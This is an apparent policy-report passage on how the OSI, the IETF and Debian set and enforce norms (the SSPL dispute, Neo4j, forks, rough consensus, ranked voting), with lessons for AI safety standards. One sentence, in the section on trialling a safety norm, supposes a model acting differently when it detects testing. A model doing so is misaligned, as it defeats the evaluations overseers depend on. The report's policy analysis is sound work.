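The reviewers also have a lot of discretion. The OSI accepts their consensus as grounds for refusing a licence even when they cannot name the test it fails, and it does not treat past approvals as precedents. This would be alarming in a regulator, but it is easier to defend in a body that can only withhold a label. Withholding the label has become a heavier penalty, though, now that governments and standards bodies refer to the OSI's list of approved licences.

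The OSI does not own the label "open source". Perens had sought to make it a certification mark, a kind of trademark for other people's products that meet a standard. The application lapsed in June 1999. In a statement reproduced in the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source Certification* (2007), Raymond admitted that the US trademark office would almost certainly reject such a descriptive phrase. He announced a different mark, "OSI Certified", and said that the OSI would have to rely on "market pressure" to protect the term itself. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell later checked the register and reported in *Open Source Property* (2020) that the OSI holds the words only as part of longer marks.

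Market pressure mostly works through office routines. A company's lawyers may approve the licences on the OSI's list in advance, so that engineers can use software under them without asking. A program under an unlisted licence needs its own legal review, and an engineer with a deadline may choose a competing program instead. The OSI has tried to strengthen these habits by asking organisations to affirm its definition publicly, according to WP Tavern's *Open Source Initiative Calls Organizations to Reaffirm Support for Its Definition*.

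### The Server Side Public License

MongoDB, an American database company, tested all this in October 2018. It had offered its database under the Affero General Public License (AGPL), an OSI-approved licence that requires anyone who modifies a program and runs it as an online service to offer users the modified source. Cloud companies could still sell access to an unmodified MongoDB and share nothing. MongoDB's Eliot Horowitz wrote that the company did not want to be the "last standing unpaid open source database developer for cloud providers".

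MongoDB responded with the Server Side Public License (SSPL). Section 13 required anyone who offered the program's functions as a service to publish the source code of the whole service under the same licence, including its management, monitoring, backup and hosting software. MongoDB put the new licence on its code on 15 October, according to a Debian bug report copied in *MongoDB SSPL v1 license and the DFSG*, and asked the OSI for approval the next day.

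In his submission, *MongoDB Server Side Public License, Version 1 (SSPL v1)*, Horowitz (2018) tried to answer the obvious objections in advance. On the ninth test, he argued that the SSPL set conditions but did not restrict anyone's use of other software. He added that the OSI already let some licences extend to software linked with a program, and that the test did not rule out a similar condition for unlinked software. On discrimination, he granted that the company had cloud providers in mind, but said that the text applied to everybody. Ordinary licences also put heavier conditions on people who distribute software than on those who only use it.

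The reviewers raised a more practical problem. Suppose a small firm hosts MongoDB databases for its customers and backs them up with a program it bought from someone else. Section 13 would oblige the firm to publish the backup program's source code, which it does not have and has no right to publish. Horowitz's second version, sent on 21 November, exempted system libraries and major components such as the operating system. Where a host lacked the right to put other programs under the SSPL, it could publish them under any licence approved by the OSI or the Free Software Foundation. This would help a host whose other tools were open source, but not the firm with the bought backup program. The new version also made MongoDB's licence rely on the OSI's list of approved licences while MongoDB was arguing with the OSI over what belonged on that list.

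In February 2019 Perens told the review list that section 13 failed the tests on fields of activity and on other software, according to another LWN comment, *SSPL is a free license* (rqosa, 2025). Horowitz then offered narrower wording, under which section 13 would apply only to a service that did much the same job as MongoDB or whose software drew most of its value from MongoDB. It would clearly not apply to a shop that kept its orders in MongoDB. But the new wording made it plainer that the licence was aimed at one kind of business.

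On 9 March Horowitz withdrew the SSPL, writing in *Approval* (Horowitz, 2019) that community consensus "does not currently appear to exist" on its source-sharing condition. Almost five months had passed without a board vote. Josh Berkus, a participant, was disappointed because he thought the list had not properly considered the licence's contents and too many replies attacked people, according to the Open Source Initiative's *March 2019 License-Review Summary* (2019). He had a point, because the licence raised a fair question about whether tests written for software on discs still suit software used over a network. But MongoDB received specific objections, had two chances to answer them and failed to fix the worst one. The OSI also changed its procedure. During the review, it proposed fixed decision dates in *Proposed license decision process*, and its current rules cite the SSPL as an example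 of a licence that nobody could comply with.

The distributors had not waited for a decision. Red Hat dropped MongoDB from its main product in January 2019, and Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, removed it later that year, according to Packt's *After Red Hat, Homebrew removes MongoDB from core formulas* (2019). Debian also decided not to accept software under the SSPL into its archive. MongoDB kept the licence, and its business kept growing because many of its customers pay for a service it hosts itself. As a result of the refusal, MongoDB lost only the open-source label and some convenient routes to users.

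When the search company Elastic moved to the SSPL in January 2021, the OSI's board finally ruled on the license. In *The SSPL is Not an Open Source License*, the directors cited Elastic's own statement that it could now stop cloud companies from selling its software as a service. They held that this broke the definition's rule against restricting fields of activity, and that calling such software open source was deception. The conclusion seems right under the definition as written, but the board reached it nearly two years after MongoDB had withdrawn the license from OSI review, and in response to another company.

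### The label in court

Falsely calling software open source can also lead to a lawsuit. From May 2018, the database company Neo4j released its enterprise edition under the AGPL plus the Commons Clause, an extra term that bars resale and some paid support. John Mark Suhy, a former business partner, helped set up a foundation that took the code, deleted the Commons Clause and released it as ONgDB under the plain AGPL. Suhy's companies promoted ONgDB as "free and open source", and Neo4j sued them.

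The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Neo4j in its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2021). It found the claim false because the licence gave only its owner the right to remove the clause. It also found that the claim mattered to buyers, who would naturally prefer a free version to a paid one. Neo4j showed that it had lost one deal worth more than $2.2 million.

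The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the result in early 2022. The OSI celebrated in *Court affirms it's false advertising to claim software is Open Source*, writing that the court had confirmed "open source" as a term of art for a specific type of licence. Mitchell (2022), in *The Open Source Initiative Did Not Win Neo4j v. PureThink*, replied that neither court had mentioned the OSI or defined the term. Both sides had agreed that the truth of the advertising depended on whether anyone could remove the Commons Clause, so the judges never had to decide what "open source" means. The trial court even called the AGPL with the Commons Clause "an open source license", which the OSI would never accept. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that defends free software licences, explained that the appeal ruling sets no precedent and upheld only a temporary order. A second appeal was still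 before the Ninth Circuit in January 2025, when the Conservancy filed a brief supporting users' right to remove added restrictions.

Mitchell's reading is better. The case shows that American advertising law can punish a seller who misuses the label, if a competitor loses sales and the seller does not contest what the label means. No defendant in this case contested the meaning, but one who did would force a court to choose a definition, and the OSI's would be the obvious candidate.

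### Leaving with the code

People who dislike how a project is run can fork it, because the definition's tests on redistribution and modification give them the right to copy and change the code. The definition therefore protects people who leave a project as well as those who run it.

Debian was divided over systemd, an "init system", which is the program that launches everything else when a Linux computer is switched on, from the network to the login screen. Systemd did this faster than the old scripts and also took over related jobs such as keeping logs. Critics thought it tied too many parts of the system together and that other software would soon stop working without it. In February 2014 Debian's Technical Committee split evenly between systemd and a rival called Upstart, and the chair's casting vote made systemd the default.

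Opponents then proposed a General Resolution to stop packages from requiring any particular init system. In the vote that autumn, which Debian lists as "init system coupling", developers chose an option stating that no resolution was needed, so individual packagers could go on relying on systemd. Ian Jackson, who had proposed the ban, resigned from the committee. Within days a group calling itself the Veteran Unix Admins announced Devuan, a fork of Debian without systemd.

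Devuan released its first stable version in 2017 and still exists. It takes most packages from Debian unchanged and replaces the ones that need systemd, so it takes little work to maintain but still depends on the project its founders left. Debian voted on systemd again in 2019 and kept it while supporting work on alternatives. It is hard to tell whether Devuan influenced that choice. The fork may have weakened the opposition, because some of the people who cared most about alternatives were working elsewhere.

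On 20 March 2024 the company behind Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory for speed, dropped the permissive BSD licence for new versions and offered users a choice between the SSPL and its own licence, according to WordDisk's *Server Side Public License*. It could not withdraw the BSD licence from earlier versions, and within days the Linux Foundation used the last of them to start a fork called Valkey, backed by Amazon, Google and Oracle. The company had good reason to expect this. Elastic's change of licence had led to the OpenSearch fork, and users of Terraform, a tool for managing cloud servers, had started OpenTofu in September 2023, according to Fast Wonder Blog.

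In May 2025 Redis added the AGPL as a third license option, which made its new version open source again under the OSI's definition. Its chief executive, Rowan Trollope, admitted that the earlier license change had hurt the company's relationship with its community, but said it had achieved its goal because Amazon and Google now maintained their own fork, Valkey. Valkey carried on after Redis's return to open source, and Redis did not win back the contributors it had lost.

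Leaders who know that contributors can take the code and leave have a reason to consult them before deciding, and to avoid decisions that would drive out the people who do the work. The strength of that reason depends on who might leave. Debian could manage without Devuan's founders, a small group of administrators, but Redis had more trouble without the engineers whom cloud companies paid to work on it. Lwin (2025) argues in *The Shifting Power Dynamics in Open Source* that the growth of the large cloud providers has drastically changed the balance of power in open source. A threat to fork protects Amazon much better than it protects a volunteer, so leaders who give way to avoid a split may be giving way to the interests that a norm ought to restrain.

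A definition also does not settle the matter permanently. Richard Fontana, who reported for the OSI's licence committee when MongoDB withdrew, told a conference in 2026 that open source goes through recurring crises as companies find new loopholes. Brockmeier (2026), in *The exploitation paradox in open source*, reports that Fontana urged people to look beyond licences.

### Gates for AI safety norms

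An AI safety norm would need somebody who, like Debian's archive team, is able and willing to keep a product from its users.

Law is the strongest way to enforce a standard. The EU's AI Office can already fine developers, and California can penalise those that break their own frameworks. But people aren't free to ignore a norm that relies on fines, so law works through a different mechanism from Debian's.

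A large buyer, such as a government or a hospital chain, can refuse to buy a model whose developer has not followed a given safety norm, without waiting for a legislature. But buyers choose which norms to enforce. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order shows how much a buyer can demand, and that its demands need not concern dangerous capabilities.

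Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out the computers on which many AI models run and sell access to other companies' models. They could refuse to host a developer that skipped its safety tests. But they also develop models and have invested in Anthropic or OpenAI. They would therefore often be judging a rival or a company they partly own, whereas Debian had no money invested in MongoDB.

Apple and Google can remove an app from their stores, though users could usually still reach the same model through a website. Website owners have less control than they thought over AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. Amazon had won a court order against Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, on the ground that it entered Amazon's systems without permission. Jones Day's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit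 cancelled the order in August 2026, reasoning that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. The court limited its ruling to the facts before it. Platforms can still use contract terms and technical blocks, but for now they have lost an anti-hacking law as a way to enforce their rules on agents.

Insurers could make cover conditional on following a norm, as fire insurers do with sprinklers. But they need a record of past losses to price the risk, and there is no such record for the worst AI accidents. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI losses from ordinary business policies. Insurers that don't cover these losses can't make cover for them conditional on following a norm.

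All these gatekeepers would have a harder job than Debian's archive team, which can judge a licence by reading it. A buyer who wants to know whether a developer tested a model properly needs access to the model and to the company's internal records, or an auditor who has that access. Complying would also be harder. The definition of open source mostly described what free software authors were already doing, while a safety norm may require a company to delay a product that is ready to sell.

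The label may be easier to copy. A body that certifies AI developers could avoid the OSI's mistake by registering an invented name as a trademark, because "safe AI" is surely at least as descriptive as "open source". It would also need a definition precise enough for a judge to apply. Neo4j won because both sides accepted the same test of whether the claim was false, whereas two AI companies might agree on very little. Only a business that has lost sales or reputation could bring that kind of case, so a rival developer could sue over a false safety label but a member of the public could not.

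### When leaving endangers everyone else

Devuan's users do no harm to Debian's users. If the fork had failed, nearly all the harm would have fallen on the people who chose it. Leaving is acceptable as a check for that reason, which does not apply to the most dangerous AI models because they could also harm people who did not choose them.

Suppose five developers agree to test whether each new model helps people make a pathogen, and to hold it back until the safeguards work. One of them leaves and releases its model early, and somebody uses it to start an outbreak, which also harms the other four developers' customers. Even a threat to leave that is never carried out does damage, because the four may loosen the test to keep the fifth in the agreement or to avoid losing business to it. In open source, the contributors who might fork a project are often people its leaders ought to listen to,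 but here the company threatening to leave is the one the norm exists to restrain.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can fork the model, remove its safeguards and share the result, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Debian would reject a licence that forbade weapons research because it restricts a field of activity, and such a licence would do little to stop a criminal anyway. A norm against this kind of harm therefore has to apply before the weights are released.

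There are still reasons to let developers leave. A committee without competitors could keep a useless test for years, and a developer might quit because it had a better one. Developers can also ignore many AI safety norms with little risk to outsiders. If a company refuses to use a common format for reporting incidents, the main result is some extra work for whoever reads the reports.

The EU's Code of Practice suggests how to keep part of the check that comes from letting people refuse a standard. Meta refused to sign but still has to meet the AI Act's duties by other means. If many developers refused as well, the code's drafters would learn that something was wrong with it, and the developers would still be bound by the duties. This works only if a legislature has already set the duties and a regulator can tell a good alternative from a bad one.

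Refusals by gatekeepers and a protected label seem worth copying for AI, though both would be weaker than in open source. The freedom to leave should carry over only where leaving does little harm to others, or where the law holds the leaver to the same duty. For the most dangerous systems, a developer with a sound objection would then have no alternative to turn to, so it would need a process that answers the objection before the rule takes effect.

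## Agreement without counting: rough consensus at the IETF

The IETF tries to answer every objection before a text takes effect. At each stage, someone judges, without a vote, whether the text has enough support and whether any objection is still unanswered.

### From draft to RFC

Anyone can write an Internet-Draft and post it in the IETF's public directory. *The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996), the basic rulebook, gives drafts no official standing. A draft lapses if nobody revises or publishes it within six months, and no company may claim that a product complies with it.

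Most authors want a working group to take on their draft. The steering group gives each working group a charter that limits its subject, and the chairs consider whether the draft fits. *Handling of Internet-Drafts by IETF Working Groups* (Farrel and Crocker, 2014) says the chairs also consider known patents and how many people want to work on the draft. Once the group adopts the draft, control over changes passes from the author to the group, and the chairs may appoint someone else as editor. Adoption does not mean that the group agrees with everything in the draft.

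IETF veterans differ on whether a working group needs rough consensus to adopt a draft. Farrel and Crocker list it as a normal step. Nottingham and Resnick (2026), in their August draft *Making Decisions in IETF Working Groups*, argue that it is unnecessary, because a group that had to agree on a draft's content before adopting it would have to finish the work before starting it.

The group then revises the text on its mailing list, sometimes for years. When the chairs think it is ready, they issue a working-group last call, which normally lasts two weeks. They judge from the discussion whether the group has reached rough consensus, a decision that *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures* (Bradner, 1998) leaves to them.

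If they decide that it has, they send the document to the steering group, which consists of the IETF's chair and the area directors, who oversee working groups on related subjects. The steering group announces a second last call to the whole IETF. It lasts at least two weeks, or four if the text did not come from a working group, and anyone may comment. Bradner worried that capable engineers who did not know the internet's history might reach "good working group consensus about a bad design". The wider last call gives people outside the group a chance to notice such a design.

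The steering group then decides whether the text is good enough and whether the IETF as a whole agrees with it. It can send the text back or publish it with a different status from the one the working group wanted. If it approves the text, an editor publishes it as an RFC.

*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014), the best-known explanation of rough consensus, did not need a working group's approval because Pete Resnick, then an engineer at Qualcomm, wrote it as an individual. The steering group asked for comments on 7 October 2013 (*Last Call*, 2013) and approved the text two revisions later, on 28 April 2014 (*Document Action*, 2014). The RFC is informational, so it offers advice and does not change the rules.

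### What counts as an answer

Resnick wrote RFC 7282 because he thought too many chairs had begun to count heads. He describes a group choosing between two data formats, A and B. The chair asks whether everyone is OK with A, and several people object. She asks about B, and even more object, so she concludes the group is stuck. Resnick thinks she should have asked whether anyone cannot live with A, and why. People who merely prefer B would then mostly stay quiet, and the group could examine whatever real problems remain.

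An IETF working group has to address objections, but it need not accommodate them. Suppose someone objects that protocol X is clumsy and that protocol Y would be easier to program. The others agree, but they already have plenty of code similar to X, and they fear that products using an untested protocol would fail to work together. Even if the objector is still unhappy, the chair can declare rough consensus for X, because the group understood the drawback and had a reason to accept it. She can't do so merely because many people said the objection was invalid. Somebody has to explain why it is invalid, and the objector should hear the explanation.

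Some apparent agreements therefore don't count as rough consensus. An objector who gets tired and tells the others to do what they want has not received an answer. Two people who each drop an objection to the other's proposal leave the document with two unsolved problems. A proposal that nobody opposes or cares about does not have consensus either.

Nottingham and Resnick's draft gives slightly weaker protection to objectors who tire of arguing, because it treats an objection as addressed if the person who raised it "declines to press it further". It tells chairs to ask people who disagreed whether they can live with the result, so silence is not enough. But a chair could still record someone who had been worn down as having withdrawn the objection.

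JTC 21 and other formal standards bodies ask whether any important group still opposes a draft on a substantial point. As Nottingham and Resnick point out, the IETF's test is looser because a group can override a sound objection if every alternative is worse. It is also stricter, because the objector does not have to be important. A student with no employer behind her can hold up a protocol if she finds a serious fault and nobody can answer it.

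### Why they hum

At meetings, a chair who wants the sense of the room may ask those in favour of a proposal to hum, and then those against. Resnick thinks this is useful for deciding where to begin the discussion. If the hum for one proposal is much louder, the chair can start by asking its opponents what is wrong with it. If a few people hum loudly for A and many hum half-heartedly for B, she might still start with A, because B's supporters may have no real objection to A. When the hums are about equal, the starting point hardly matters, and some groups have tossed a coin to choose it. The proposal that wins the toss still fails if someone finds a fatal flaw in it.

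A chair could learn as much from a show of hands as from a hum, but a show of hands encourages people to think that the numbers decide the matter. Hums can also mislead, because some people hum along with the crowd and the order of the questions can change the result. Resnick advises a chair who already senses agreement not to take a hum, because a roomful of people humming in favour may silence the one person who has noticed a problem. Instead, she should say what she thinks the group has agreed and ask whether anyone has concerns.

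### A hundred to five, and five to a hundred

In the first of Resnick's two test cases, more than a hundred people are working on a protocol. A few of them warn that it will clog networks because it has no way to slow down when traffic is heavy. Nobody replies. The chair issues a last call, and a hundred people write in to say that the document is ready. Resnick concludes that there is not even rough consensus, because nobody has answered the warning. His conclusion would be the same if only one person had raised it and had since disappeared.

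In the second case, half a dozen experts do all the work while others look on. One expert wants to replace a well-known algorithm with a more elegant one that runs especially well on his own hardware. The others reply that the existing algorithm also runs acceptably on his hardware and that a new one is riskier. The chair decides that they have answered his argument. He then recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues who have never taken part, to post messages supporting his algorithm. The chair asks each of them for any information the group has not considered, and none of them replies. She can still declare rough consensus for the existing algorithm, though only about five people support it and a hundred support the new one.

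Resnick admits that this may be the hardest call a chair could face, that an appeal against it would be extremely difficult to judge, and that such a group might discredit the idea of rough consensus. Still, the method makes it pointless to recruit supporters who have nothing to say. The recruits in his example also revealed themselves by falling silent. Today a salesman could ask a chatbot for a fluent technical reply, so a chair might have to read a hundred plausible arguments, although she could still ignore their number.

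Rough consensus protects minorities by giving the chair considerable power. The result depends on her judgement of whether a reply answers an objection, and she may share an employer with one side. Nottingham and Resnick's draft says chairs should not judge consensus on documents they wrote themselves. A chair who overrides an objection after a full discussion must publish her reasoning, and if she accepts that the problem is real, she must name the alternatives she considered worse. Participants can appeal her decision.

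The IETF's official guidelines do not fully match Resnick's account. Under Bradner's 1998 text, the "dominant view" of a group generally prevails, and chairs may use a show of hands or a hum to determine consensus. Bradner adds that 51 per cent is not rough consensus and 99 per cent is better than rough. If a hundred people attended a meeting and only a few people on the mailing list disagree with its decision, the chair should treat the decision as confirmed. Resnick's first case has similar numbers but the opposite result. A chair could reconcile the two by assuming that Bradner's few dissenters had no unanswered objection, but Bradner does not say so.

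The IETF's July 2026 draft replacement for these guidelines drops the percentages but keeps the "dominant view". Nottingham and Resnick would drop both. Until the IETF chooses, people who lose an argument cannot be sure which test they failed. This is awkward for the IETF because its claim to legitimacy depends on its conduct matching its stated procedures.

### Running code and the defeat of OSI

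In a 1992 talk, the computer scientist David Clark told IETF participants that they rejected "kings, presidents and voting" and believed in "rough consensus and running code". Running code means working implementations, which show that people can build and use a specification. Programmers who try to implement a specification find gaps that its readers missed, and a working program can settle a dispute about whether a design is feasible.

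TCP/IP's victory over the official OSI protocols is the usual evidence for this approach. Bucknall and colleagues contrast OSI's committees, which wrote specifications before anyone had implemented them, with the engineers who improved the internet's protocols by testing and deploying them.

The history of TCP/IP supports running code better than rough consensus. The specifications for TCP/IP date from September 1981, more than four years before the IETF existed. The Defense Department shut off the ARPANET's older protocol on 1 January 1983, so users had to switch whether they agreed or not. The growth of the web after 1993 made TCP/IP practically impossible to replace.

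TCP/IP had public money and a head start as well as working software, and we cannot tell from a single contest how much each of them mattered. Some of the OSI committees' work was also useful, including X.509, the format for the digital certificates that websites use for HTTPS.

The IETF also requires less running code than its motto suggests. Under Bradner's 1996 rules, a specification usually needs no implementation to become a Proposed Standard, the first level, although having one helps. Bucknall and colleagues, by contrast, write that the process required working implementations alongside proposals. The steering group may insist on an implementation for the internet's core protocols. To reach the next level, a specification needed at least two independent implementations that worked together, and its authors had to remove any feature not demonstrated in this way. The IETF later cut the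 three levels to two, and the draft replacement rules by Salz and Bradner (2026) keep two. According to IETF slides, that draft reached its third working-group last call in July 2026.

Many important specifications never advance beyond the first level, Proposed Standard. The IETF published version 1.3 of TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, at that level in 2018, and much of the web now relies on it. Engineers had already tested drafts in real browsers, though the rules did not generally require this for a Proposed Standard.

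### What consensus costs

In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), the economist Timothy Simcoe studied why the IETF became slower to agree on standards between 1993 and 2003, when the internet turned from a research network into a business. Commercial conflict was one possible cause, but the technology was also becoming more complicated. To separate the two, Simcoe compared documents intended as standards with informational and experimental ones. Companies have less reason to fight over a text that will not become a standard, whereas complexity should delay both kinds. He also estimated how commercial each working group was based on its participants.

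He linked the slowdown to conflicts over who would gain from a standard. The study is good evidence that consensus slows when more money is at stake, but it cannot show that the extra time was wasted. A company that delays a standard to protect its own product may also expose a real fault in the standard.

Delay would probably harm a safety norm more than a protocol. Companies that argue over a protocol usually want some standard in the end, because customers want products that work together. An AI developer that dislikes a proposed safety test may be content if no test ever appears, and it could delay the test by raising one reasonable objection after another.

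### Does the IETF meet Habermas's test?

In *Habermas@Discourse.Net* (2003), the law professor Michael Froomkin argued that the IETF comes close to meeting the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's standard for valid norms. Habermas holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a rational discussion. Anyone must be able to join the discussion and question any claim, and participants must persuade each other without threats. Few real institutions come close to this. Froomkin argued that the IETF does because its discussions are open and on the public record, and because participants give reasons and keep examining whether their own procedures are fair. Resnick's RFC, written a decade later, is a good example of that self-examination.

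One objection to Froomkin's argument is that some people can use an open mailing list much more easily than others. Taking part requires good English, technical knowledge and a lot of spare time, unless an employer pays for it. Bucknall and colleagues cite critics who also complain of "confrontational working practices" that shut out non-profit organisations. These objections don't refute Froomkin's argument, since an institution can come closer to an ideal than its rivals and still fall short of it.

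A more serious difficulty is that Habermas's condition covers everyone affected, and most internet users have never heard of the IETF. Nottingham and Resnick acknowledge that its decisions increasingly affect people who take no part in them and that its process is not representative. They write that the IETF's legitimacy rests on its expertise and the success of its output. Resnick's RFC likewise treats consensus as a way to reach the best technical result. In Scharpf's terms, this is a claim to output legitimacy. Engineers can make it because people can see that their protocols work, but people writing a safety norm have no such record when they start.

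### Trying out a safety norm

A committee writing an AI safety standard could test a draft before adopting it. Suppose the draft requires developers to measure how much a model helps an untrained person grow a dangerous virus, and to withhold the model above a certain score. Two teams working separately could build the test from the text alone and run it on the same model. If their scores were very different, the text would be too vague to enforce, however many committee members liked it. The committee could then borrow the IETF's old rule and remove any requirement that two teams had not reproduced.

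They could also apply the whole draft to a real model, preferably one already on sale, so the developer has less to lose from the result. They would learn how many weeks the tests take, which records the company has to hand over, and whether the draft would have changed the decision to release. If the draft would have approved every model so far, they should at least be able to describe one it would stop.

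Such trials would catch vague and unworkable rules, but they could not show that a test measures danger. When two programs exchange data correctly, the protocol has served its purpose. But two teams might get identical scores from a virology quiz that is a poor measure of whether the model would help somebody at a laboratory bench. A model might also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. The most direct evidence would be an attack, which is too harmful to wait for.

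Other safety norms concern conduct, such as who may approve a release or how soon a company must report an accident. The IETF does not ask for running code when writing its own rules of this kind. *Protocol Action*, its approval notice for a policy on disruptive participants, states that a process document has no implementations to report. Safety bodies could do better by holding drills, such as simulating an accident on a Friday evening and timing how long the news takes to reach the regulator.

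### When reviewers cannot see the evidence

Resnick's method relies on people explaining their objections to the group. Suppose a biologist notices that the virus test overlooks a technique that a model could teach. Describing the technique on a public mailing list would spread it, but if she keeps it to herself, the chair may have to dismiss her objection, because under Nottingham and Resnick's draft an objection does not bear on the merits if nobody can explain the reasoning behind it. If the chair instead trusted her because of her job, anyone with access to secrets could block a norm.

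Cryptographers have had to decide how far to trust secret advice, and the right answer has varied even when the advice came from the same agency. In the 1970s the US National Security Agency (NSA) influenced the design of the Data Encryption Standard, and the reasons for some details stayed secret. Many outsiders suspected a hidden weakness, but around 1990 academic researchers worked out a powerful new attack and found that those details protected the standard against it. In 2006 the standards agency NIST approved a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted. The next year, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen its constants might be able to predict its output. NIST withdrew it in 2014, after leaked documents had led many people to conclude that the NSA had planted the weakness.

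A safety body could show hazardous evidence to a small panel of cleared people whom the developers did not choose. The panel would publish its conclusion, any dissent and as much of its reasoning as it safely could, and the open group would debate everything else. If the panel wanted a stricter rule for reasons it could not disclose, the rule could expire after a year unless the panel made its case again. Software engineers can usually publish a flaw once they have fixed it, but a recipe for a virus stays dangerous, so some of the panel's reasons might never become public. Trade secrets deserve less protection. A developer that calls a test unworkable can show the panel its data without endangering anyone, and it should lose the argument if it refuses.

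The duty to answer objections would transfer to AI almost unchanged. The chairs of the EU's Code of Practice could have published a reply to each substantial objection, and American agencies already have to respond to significant comments on the regulations they propose. The IETF's emphasis on running code would transfer to tests and reporting rules. The chair's discretion would work poorly where people disagree about how much risk is acceptable, because weighing one group's safety against another's profits is a political choice that a legislature or regulator should make. The same authority should set a deadline and a fallback rule, so that companies that would prefer no norm gain nothing by delaying.

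## Agreement by ranked vote: Debian's General Resolutions

Debian keeps a list of its developers, so they can vote when discussion doesn't settle something, whereas the IETF has no list of members and its chairs have to weigh arguments. A vote ends disputes that might otherwise run for years, whether or not anyone has answered the losing side's arguments. Much therefore depends on which proposals reach the ballot and how the votes are counted.

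### Getting a text onto the ballot

Any developer can propose a resolution by posting it on a public mailing list, but it needs sponsors, known as "seconds". Debian's constitution requires five if the project has a hundred or more developers. The leader and the Technical Committee need none. Anyone who dislikes a proposal can write a rival text, and if it gets five sponsors, both go on the same ballot. Seconding a text does not commit anyone to vote for it. In 2026 Russ Allbery seconded one text that accepted AI-assisted work and another that disallowed AI output.

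Discussion lasts between two and three weeks, and the project leader can lengthen or shorten those limits by a week. A new or amended text gives everyone another week to respond, up to the maximum. A proposer may withdraw a resolution, as happened in 2025 with one on AI models, but another developer can take the text over. When the discussion ends, the project secretary calls the vote.

Before January 2022, the developer who started a resolution had special control over when voting began. Allbery proposed the current rules partly because a proposer could use that control to cut off discussion while opponents were still drafting their own texts. According to Debian's record of the reform, similar problems had caused conflict in the systemd dispute and in two later votes.

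Every ballot also includes "None of the above". A voter who ranks a text below it marks that text as unacceptable. The option used to be called "Further Discussion". Allbery thought that name discouraged people from ranking it highly, since they might want to reject a proposal without discussing it further. It still won occasionally. Wolf (2016), in *Proposing a GR to repeal the 2005 vote for declassification*, recalls that it beat a proposal about the archives of Debian's private mailing list by 134 votes to 118.

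The constitution also requires a text to reach a quorum of 3Q, where Q is half the square root of the number of developers. In August 2026 there were 1,045 developers, which put the quorum at 48.49, so at least 49 of them had to rank a text above "None of the above". Voss explains in *Quorum in the Debian Voting System* that the main purpose is to remove weakly supported texts before the rest of the count. This is better than a turnout requirement, which can let opponents defeat a proposal by not voting. In Debian a vote against a text never helps it reach its quorum, so its opponents have no reason to abstain.

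Most texts need more voters to rank them above "None of the above" than below it. Founding documents and changes to the constitution need at least three voters to rank them above it for every one who ranks them below.

### Secret ballots

Debian used to publish each voter's name beside their ranking, except in elections for leader. During a 2021 vote, several developers said this made them uncomfortable about voting. A resolution in March 2022 proposed hiding the names. Holger Levsen, who wanted to keep public votes, argued that a ballot could not be both fully secret and fully transparent, and that a system only some people could check was undemocratic.

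The winning text tried to meet his concern. The secretary still publishes every ranking, so anyone can repeat the count, but a code replaces each voter's name. Debian generates a separate key for each voter, who can use it to find her own line on the sheet and confirm that the secretary counted her vote. Her colleagues can't see how she ranked their proposals.

The change amended the constitution, so it needed a three-to-one majority. It got 185 votes to 61, according to Debian, and would have failed with one more vote against. Felix Lechner, who had seconded the winning text and was running for project leader, questioned the result and called for a new vote. LWN's *Debian decides to allow secret votes* noted that the constitution had no provision for one.

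Four years later, Raphaël Hertzog wrote in *Debian's General Resolution on AI and LLM* (2026) that he was glad of the secrecy. He had friends on every side of the argument about AI and hesitated twice before making his own views public.

### How the count works

Voters rank as many of the options as they like and may rank several equally. Any options they leave out share last place. The count has four steps.

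1. Compare each text with "None of the above". Drop any text that misses its quorum or the majority it needs.
2. Compare the remaining texts in pairs. One text defeats another if more voters rank it higher, and voters who ranked the two equally don't count.
3. If one text defeats all the others, it wins. Such a text is called the Condorcet winner.
4. If there is no Condorcet winner, find the Schwartz set, described below. If its members defeat one another, cancel the weakest of those defeats and look for the Schwartz set again. Repeat this until no defeats remain within the set.

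The secretary's software finds the Schwartz set by following chains of defeats. If A defeats B and B defeats C, then A has a chain to C. A text belongs to the set if it has a chain to every text that has a chain to it. When a Condorcet winner exists, the set contains only that text.

Otherwise the defeats usually form a circle. Suppose a hundred people are deciding whether AI developers must publish their full safety test results, a summary, or nothing, and everyone finds all three options acceptable. Forty prefer the full results, then a summary, then nothing. Thirty-five prefer a summary, then nothing, then the full results, because they think the details might help criminals. The other twenty-five prefer nothing, then the full results, then a summary, because they think a summary could mislead people.

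The full results defeat a summary by 65 to 35, and a summary defeats publishing nothing by 75 to 25. But publishing nothing defeats the full results by 60 to 40, so all three proposals are in the Schwartz set. Under Debian's rules, the strength of a defeat depends mainly on the number of votes on the winning side, so the 60-vote defeat is the weakest and is dropped. The full results are then undefeated and win.

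Sixty people would still rather publish nothing. With either of the other outcomes, more people would have preferred a particular alternative, 65 in one case and 75 in the other. If several texts remain at the end of the procedure and none defeats another, the leader's casting vote decides, though *The Debian Voting System* describes this as very rare.

A text can lose even though more voters accept it than accept the winner. In the January 2022 vote on Allbery's reform, Wouter Verhelst's alternative would have made it easier to extend the discussion. Voters ranked Verhelst's version above the default option by 188 to 17, and they ranked Allbery's above it by 180 to 24. But 107 voters preferred Allbery's version to Verhelst's and 82 preferred Verhelst's, so Allbery's became the rule.

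### Eight texts on language models

In February 2026 Lucas Nussbaum, a former Debian project leader, sent the project's voting list a draft that would allow AI-assisted contributions. In July Matthias Geiger proposed amending the Social Contract to ban them, and other developers added seven more texts, including a revised one from Nussbaum. The ballot text ran to more than 5,000 words and the current project leader extended the deadline by a week, according to Pixel Magazine's *Debian leva a IA a votos com oito propostas concorrentes* (2026).

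The table gives the official result from Debian. In each pair of figures, the number of voters who preferred the text comes first.

| Option | What the text would do | Against "None of the above" | Against Option 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ban AI-assisted contributions in the Social Contract | 144–257 | 115–287 |
| 2 | Allow them on conditions, including disclosure | 267–139 | 148–203 |
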